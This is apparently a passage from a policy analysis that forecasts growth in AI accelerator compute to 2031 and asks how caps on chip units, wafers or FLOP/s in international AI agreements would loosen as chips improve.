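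The long-run trend is a more useful guide over ten years than over five. A new manufacturing method takes many years to get from the laboratory to volume production, so an accelerator sold in 2031 will mostly use methods that are already public. Adding up known gains therefore works fairly well over five years, but ten years leaves more time for something unexpected that this sum would miss.

### Earlier predictions that progress would end

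| Forecast | Predicted limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Study of gate insulators, 2000 | Insulation under the gate can't be thinner than about 1.3 nanometres | Chipmakers switched to other insulating materials from 2007 |
| Early IRDS white paper | No room for contacts between gates by about 2024 | Gates have almost stopped getting closer, but density still rises |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019 | 5 nanometres is the last process | 3-nanometre accelerators are on sale, and 2-nanometre production began in 2025 |
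| *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, 2020 | Specialised chips soon stall | Throughput per transistor stalled at 16 bits but not at 8 or 4 |
| IRDS, 2020 and 2022 | Basic dimensions stop shrinking around 2028 | Undecided, though TSMC plans denser processes through 2029 |

Epoch AI's review of the literature includes both the first forecast and the 2022 edition of the IRDS. The insulator study is typical in that its physics was sound but its limit applied to only one material. An ideal layer of silicon dioxide has to be about 0.7 nanometres thick to block current, and rough surfaces add at least another 0.6. But a different material can be thicker and still give the gate the same control, so the limit didn't apply to transistors in general.

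Forecasters have been fairly good at identifying which dimension would stop shrinking, but poor at judging how that would affect the whole chip. This record favours extrapolation only weakly, because it contains just a handful of examples, two of the forecasts in the table concern the same roadmap, and people remember failed predictions that growth would end better than failed predictions that it would continue. Many predictions of growth have failed too. For example, TSMC promised a much larger density gain for N5 than it delivered, and Nvidia's four-die Rubin Ultra now seems unlikely to appear.

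### Epoch AI's plateau model

The most detailed forecast of an end to GPU progress is Epoch AI's. The researchers began with 21 features of a GPU and kept two, the number of cores and the process size. (A core here is one of the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, not a Tensor Core.) These two explain 95% of the variation in 32-bit performance on a logarithmic scale:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

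By this formula, doubling the cores raises performance by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. In the data, core counts grew by 29% a year and process size shrank by 14% a year. Together, these changes give performance growth of 34% a year, about four-fifths of it from cores. This split doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, because smaller transistors made room for more cores.

The model then adds two limits. The first is the size at which transistors stop shrinking, which Epoch AI drew at random from a distribution mostly between 0.7 nanometres (slightly more than the width of a silicon atom) and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, so the second limit is the minimum number of transistors per core. Epoch AI put it somewhere around the range between 600,000, the lowest figure in the dataset, and about 2.4 million, the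 lowest for a GPU common in machine learning.

In the median of 1,000 model runs with different random values, the fastest GPUs reach the first limit in 2030 and the second in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

#### How Rubin compares

NVIDIA lists Rubin's ordinary 32-bit peak as 130 teraFLOP/s, which is already above the lowest plateau in the forecast. The highest plateau is 7.7 times Rubin's peak.

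Growth has been slower than the model's rate. The H100's ordinary 32-bit rate was about 66 teraFLOP/s, based on Epoch AI's finding that its 16-bit Tensor Cores were about 15 times as fast. Rubin doubled that in four years, or 19% a year, compared with 29% in Epoch AI's trend for the fastest GPUs. Rubin also has twice as many dies, so 32-bit throughput per die has not grown.

This looks like an early plateau, but its cause differs from the one in the model. Nvidia had enough transistors to add far more 32-bit cores and used them for Tensor Cores and memory instead. At 2.38 GHz and two operations per cycle, 130 teraFLOP/s takes about 27,300 cores, so Rubin has about 12 million transistors per core, whereas the model projected a fall towards one or two million.

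#### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI's predicted plateau excludes Tensor Cores, which now do most of the arithmetic in AI. Rubin's dense 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is four times the top of the predicted plateau, and its 4-bit peak is 35 times the top. Compute for AI could keep growing even if 32-bit throughput never rose again.

The model also leaves out 3D stacking, and it includes heat only indirectly, through some of the size estimates behind its first limit. It treats larger chips as a minor factor. Epoch AI argued that even a tenfold increase in die area would raise performance only by about √10, or 3.2 times, based on a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule. But that rule describes the effect of making a single processor core more complex. An accelerator repeats the same block many times, and Blackwell's second die roughly doubled the chip's peak performance.

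Epoch AI's other reason for ignoring size was that a larger GPU doesn't provide more compute per dollar. That is reasonable for a study of AI progress in general, but for a cap on the number of accelerators, compute per dollar is irrelevant and size is one of the most important variables.

The first limit also wrongly applies an atomic distance to the name of a process. Epoch AI knew that "process size" is not a real measurement, but found that it had closely tracked the size of the smallest part of a transistor. Imec expects to reach A7, nominally 0.7 nanometres, in 2033 and A3 in 2038, with gates still about 40 nanometres apart. On that schedule, process names will pass the model's limit while density keeps rising because cells get shorter. The model's dates are therefore not a good reason to assume that a chip cap will stop loosening in the 2030s.

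### Newer forecasts

More recent forecasts expect slower growth but no plateau. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, commenting online as romeo, estimated that FLOP/s per unit of chip area had grown by a factor of 1.35 a year at constant precision, with denser transistors contributing a factor of 1.25 and chip design 1.1. Assuming no artificial general intelligence by 2045, Dean expected transistor density to grow by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year until then, and FLOP/s per unit of area by about 1.25.

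Those numbers are somewhat higher than TSMC's plans support. Density growth of 7% a year and design gains of 10% would multiply to 1.18x a year instead of 1.25x. Dean's forecast also allows for occasional jumps from new ways of making chips, which could make up the difference over two decades but probably not by 2031. The forecast covers growth per unit of chip area, so any increase in silicon per package would add to it.

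*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated the growth of whole systems. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is 10 petaFLOP/s per chip, 2.5 times Rubin's peak. A system that opens in mid-2030 would mostly use chips from 2029 or earlier, so 16-bit throughput per chip would have to rise by about 36% to 44% a year from 2026 to reach that level. From Blackwell to Rubin it rose by 31% a year, measured over the 1.75 years between their first quarters of large sales.

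Estimates of how far chips could ultimately improve are less useful for setting a cap. Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. At 7% a year, even a 20-fold gain would take about 44 years.

A cap would limit the world's total AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects growth in that total to slow from about 2.2 times a year in 2026 to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because there are too few EUV lithography machines. It measures compute in gigawatts of data-centre power, so gains in operations per watt would add to those rates.

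### A projection to 2031

The projection below starts from Rubin's dense 4-bit peak of 35 petaFLOP/s in 2026 and multiplies it by the gains that seem possible over five years. These gains are illustrative judgements, not measurements, and the clock rate is held constant.

| Gain from 2026 to 2031 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Compute dies per package | 1× (two dies) | 2× (four dies) | 5× (ten dies) |
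| Design | 1× | 1.3× | 2× |
| Precision | 1× | 1× | 2× |
| **Transistor ceiling** (product of the above) | 1.2× | 3.6× | 32× |
| Operations per second that each die's power allows | 1.3× | 2.5× | 5.2× |
| **Power ceiling** (power gain × gain in dies) | 1.3× | 5× | 26× |
| **Compute per accelerator** (lower ceiling) | 1.2× | 3.6× | 26× |
| Annual growth | 4% | 29% | 92% |

For density, the low value assumes that accelerators in 2031 still use TSMC's A16 process, the middle value assumes they use A12, and the high value assumes density grows 10% a year. The ten-die value is the number TSMC says its largest package could hold in 2028. The high value for design assumes that chip designers again replace high-precision circuits with 4-bit ones, and the high value for precision assumes that the number of bits halves once more.

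The power row combines watts per die with operations per joule. In the low case, watts stay at Rubin's level and efficiency improves by 5% a year, as it did at 16 bits from the H100 to Rubin. In the middle case, watts rise by a quarter and efficiency improves by 15% a year. In the high case, watts rise by half and efficiency improves by 28% a year, the recent rate at 8 bits.

In the middle case, an accelerator in 2031 would reach about 127 petaFLOP/s and use about 4,200 watts. Known cooling methods could handle that if the four dies sit side by side. If Nvidia stacks them and has to lower the clock speed by a fifth, the performance gain falls from 3.6-fold to 2.9-fold, and the latter equals growth of 24% a year.

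The low and high columns are extremes, because the factors are unlikely to all be low or all be high. Changing one factor at a time shows which matters most.

| Factor changed, others at middle values | Five-year gain | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per package | 1.8–9.1× | 13–56% |
| Design | 2.8–5.0× | 23–38% |
| Precision | 3.6–5.0× | 29–38% |
| Power | 2.6–3.6× | 21–29% |
| Logic density | 3.1–4.2× | 26–33% |

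The number of dies affects the growth estimate far more than any other factor. Growth is 13% a year with two dies, well below every historical trend, and 56% with ten, close to the 60% that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured. TSMC already plans the larger packages, so the number of dies depends only partly on technical limits and heavily on what manufacturers and buyers are willing to pay for.

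Logic density, the usual subject of arguments about the end of Moore's law, has the narrowest range of annual growth. In the middle case, the number of transistors is the limit, so extra power alone adds nothing, although in practice a designer could use it to raise the clock speed. Power limits the gains from design and precision to 5 times, but that limit may be slightly too strict because a shorter number format would also save energy.

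The number of dies per package also rises in jumps. Going from two dies to four doubles a package's compute in one generation, but the next generation may add little, so growth measured over one or two years is a poor guide to the five-year rate.

### What growth does to a constant cap

Suppose an agreement allows one million accelerators a year, indefinitely. If they were all Rubins, the first year's quota would provide 35 zettaFLOP/s at 4 bits (a zettaFLOP/s is a million petaFLOP/s). The table shows how much more the same quota would provide later. The last column compares the total compute of all accelerators still in use, assuming each lasts five years, with that of the same number of first-year models.

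| Annual growth per accelerator | Permitted annual compute after 5 years | After 10 years | Compute in use after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2.5× | 6× | 4.4× |
| 1.36× | 4.7× | 22× | 13× |
| 1.6× | 10.5× | 110× | 53× |

The fastest rate permits about four times as much compute as the slowest after five years, and almost 18 times as much after ten. Compute in use lags behind these limits because older accelerators remain in service.

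The assumed growth rate matters even more for a cap meant to last for decades. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply could by themselves provide 15 to 30 years of delay in many cases. If those restrictions fixed the number of accelerators, permitted annual compute would rise 15-fold over 15 years if compute per accelerator grew by a factor of 1.2 a year, 100-fold at 1.36 and more than 1,100-fold at 1.6.

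### Units, wafers or FLOP/s

An agreement could instead limit the number of wafers that factories process for accelerators, or the total FLOP/s of the accelerators they make. Each kind of cap loosens for different reasons.

| Source of growth | Cap on units | Cap on wafers | Cap on FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dies per package | Loosens | No effect | No effect |
| Denser transistors | Loosens | Loosens | No effect |
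| Better chip design | Loosens | Loosens | No effect |
| Higher clock rate from more power | Loosens | Loosens | No effect |
| Fewer bits per number | Loosens | Loosens | Depends on how the cap counts precision |
| Fewer defective dies | No effect | Loosens | No effect |
| Better software or faster memory | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |

Adding dies to each accelerator loosens a cap on units but not a cap on wafers, because every extra die uses up part of the wafer quota. In the middle case, leaving out the gain from dies reduces growth from 29% to 13% a year, and the range narrows from 4–92% to 4–39%. A wafer cap therefore loosens more slowly and is easier to forecast. It would need rules about which wafers count, since base dies and memory come from separate wafers.

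A cap on FLOP/s seems to avoid the forecasting problem, because the number of chips it allows falls as chips get faster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a limit of 5,000 teraFLOP/s per developer, which would allow 16 A100s or 5 H100s. At 16 bits, the same limit would allow two B200s or one Rubin.

It is hard to choose which precision a FLOP/s cap should measure. A cap on 16-bit throughput alone would count one Rubin as 1.6 Blackwells, although Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The US export score, which multiplies operations per second by bit length, works better if regulators use each chip's highest score across precisions. Blackwell scores 40,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits, while Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4. A FLOP/s cap also requires inspectors to verify each chip's throughput, which is harder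 than counting packages.

### Growth assumptions in published proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to a unit cap. It proposes limits on how many high-performance AI chips the world may make, with national quotas and production licences. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change. The proposal doesn't specify how fast chips will improve, so it relies on those adjustments. It would also require manufacturers to record every batch of wafers for inspectors, and the same records could support a wafer cap.

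Other plans count something closer to compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so newer chips count for more. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would limit the compute used to develop AI systems instead of chip output. According to Rodriguez and Cox, governments in *AI 2040* trade compute permits and hold growth to one doubling a year. If that means compute doubles and each accelerator improves by 36% a year, the number of accelerators could still rise by 47% a year.

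*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of an AI company's compute that goes to making models more capable. It converts different GPUs into a common unit so that a company couldn't evade the limit by switching to faster chips. But with a fixed share of 15%, the permitted amount of compute would still rise with the number of accelerators and the compute of each.

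US export policy has used named products to define limits. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) describes a possible limit that would also count AMD's similar MI325. Because the limit covers specific models, it wouldn't loosen when Nvidia released a faster chip. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, so 75,000 H200s match the peak rate of about 18,500 Rubins at 16 bits, or 8,600 at 8 bits. Fudan University describes a withdrawn US draft that would have set its lowest tier at fewer than 1,000 GB300 GPUs "or chips with equivalent computing capacity".

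Consumer hardware needs a similar adjustment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the *AI 2040* plan would consider tradable permits or redesigned chips if consumer hardware production were on course to reach about twice its current level. If that threshold counts devices, and compute per device grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, their combined compute could double in less than four years without triggering it.

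### What a unit cap would reward

Past growth rates come from a market where buyers could order more accelerators whenever that was cheaper than buying larger ones. A unit cap would remove that option. Each permitted accelerator would become more valuable, and manufacturers would try to fit as much compute as possible into it.

The reported switch to a two-die Rubin Ultra shows how a unit cap could change designs. Two packages with two dies each are a good substitute for one with four in an open market, but under a cap they would use twice as much of the quota. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to accept the four-die package's extra cost and lower yield. If the cap counted only finished packages, those that failed in assembly wouldn't use any quota.

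A cap on the number of accelerators would give manufacturers a reason to move to wafer-sized processors. The Cerebras WSE-3 has about 12 times as many transistors as Rubin and could count as one accelerator. Manufacturers would also have more reason to raise power limits, add cache dies and stop selling slower models. An agreement could discourage this by defining a unit as one compute die of standard size, or by giving larger packages a higher weight. The more closely those weights followed performance, the closer the unit cap would come to being a cap on FLOP/s.

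Under a pure unit cap, this incentive is a reason to plan for growth above the middle case. The two-die case, with growth of 13% a year, assumes a market where large packages aren't worth their cost, but the cap would make them worth it.

### Guessing too high and guessing too low

To hold permitted compute constant, an agreement could reduce the quota each year to offset the expected gain per accelerator. If negotiators expected growth of 36% a year, they would cut the quota by about 26% a year, from one million accelerators to 215,000 after five years. If accelerators actually improved by 60% a year, permitted compute after those five years would be 2.3 times the intended level. If they improved by 20% a year, permitted compute would be 47% below the intended level.

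A guess that is too low allows more compute than the parties intended, and by the time they notice, the accelerators are already in data centres. Governments could try to retire some of them, but the owners would resist. The excess does shrink as the chips reach the end of their lives. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, recommends stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a chip typically lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing. If a loose cap led to factories equipped for very large packages, its effects would last longer.

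Overestimating growth deprives medicine, science and business of compute that the parties had considered safe. It also gives governments a reason to leave the agreement or cheat. Negotiators can correct the mistake by raising the quota, but production would take time to recover if manufacturers had closed factories or cancelled new ones.

Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the cap. If crossing some level of compute could cause a catastrophe, assuming fast growth is safer, as long as the agreement can survive a strict quota. If the cap is meant to slow research on algorithms, a precise growth estimate matters less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated that a limit of 8 H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations it catalogued, and that doubling a limit changes that share relatively little.

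Regular reviews would reduce both risks. Nvidia usually announces an accelerator one to two years before it ships, so a body that reset the quota every year could rely mostly on published specifications. These can change late, as Rubin's power limit did, but an error that lasts one year is much smaller than one that compounds for five or ten.
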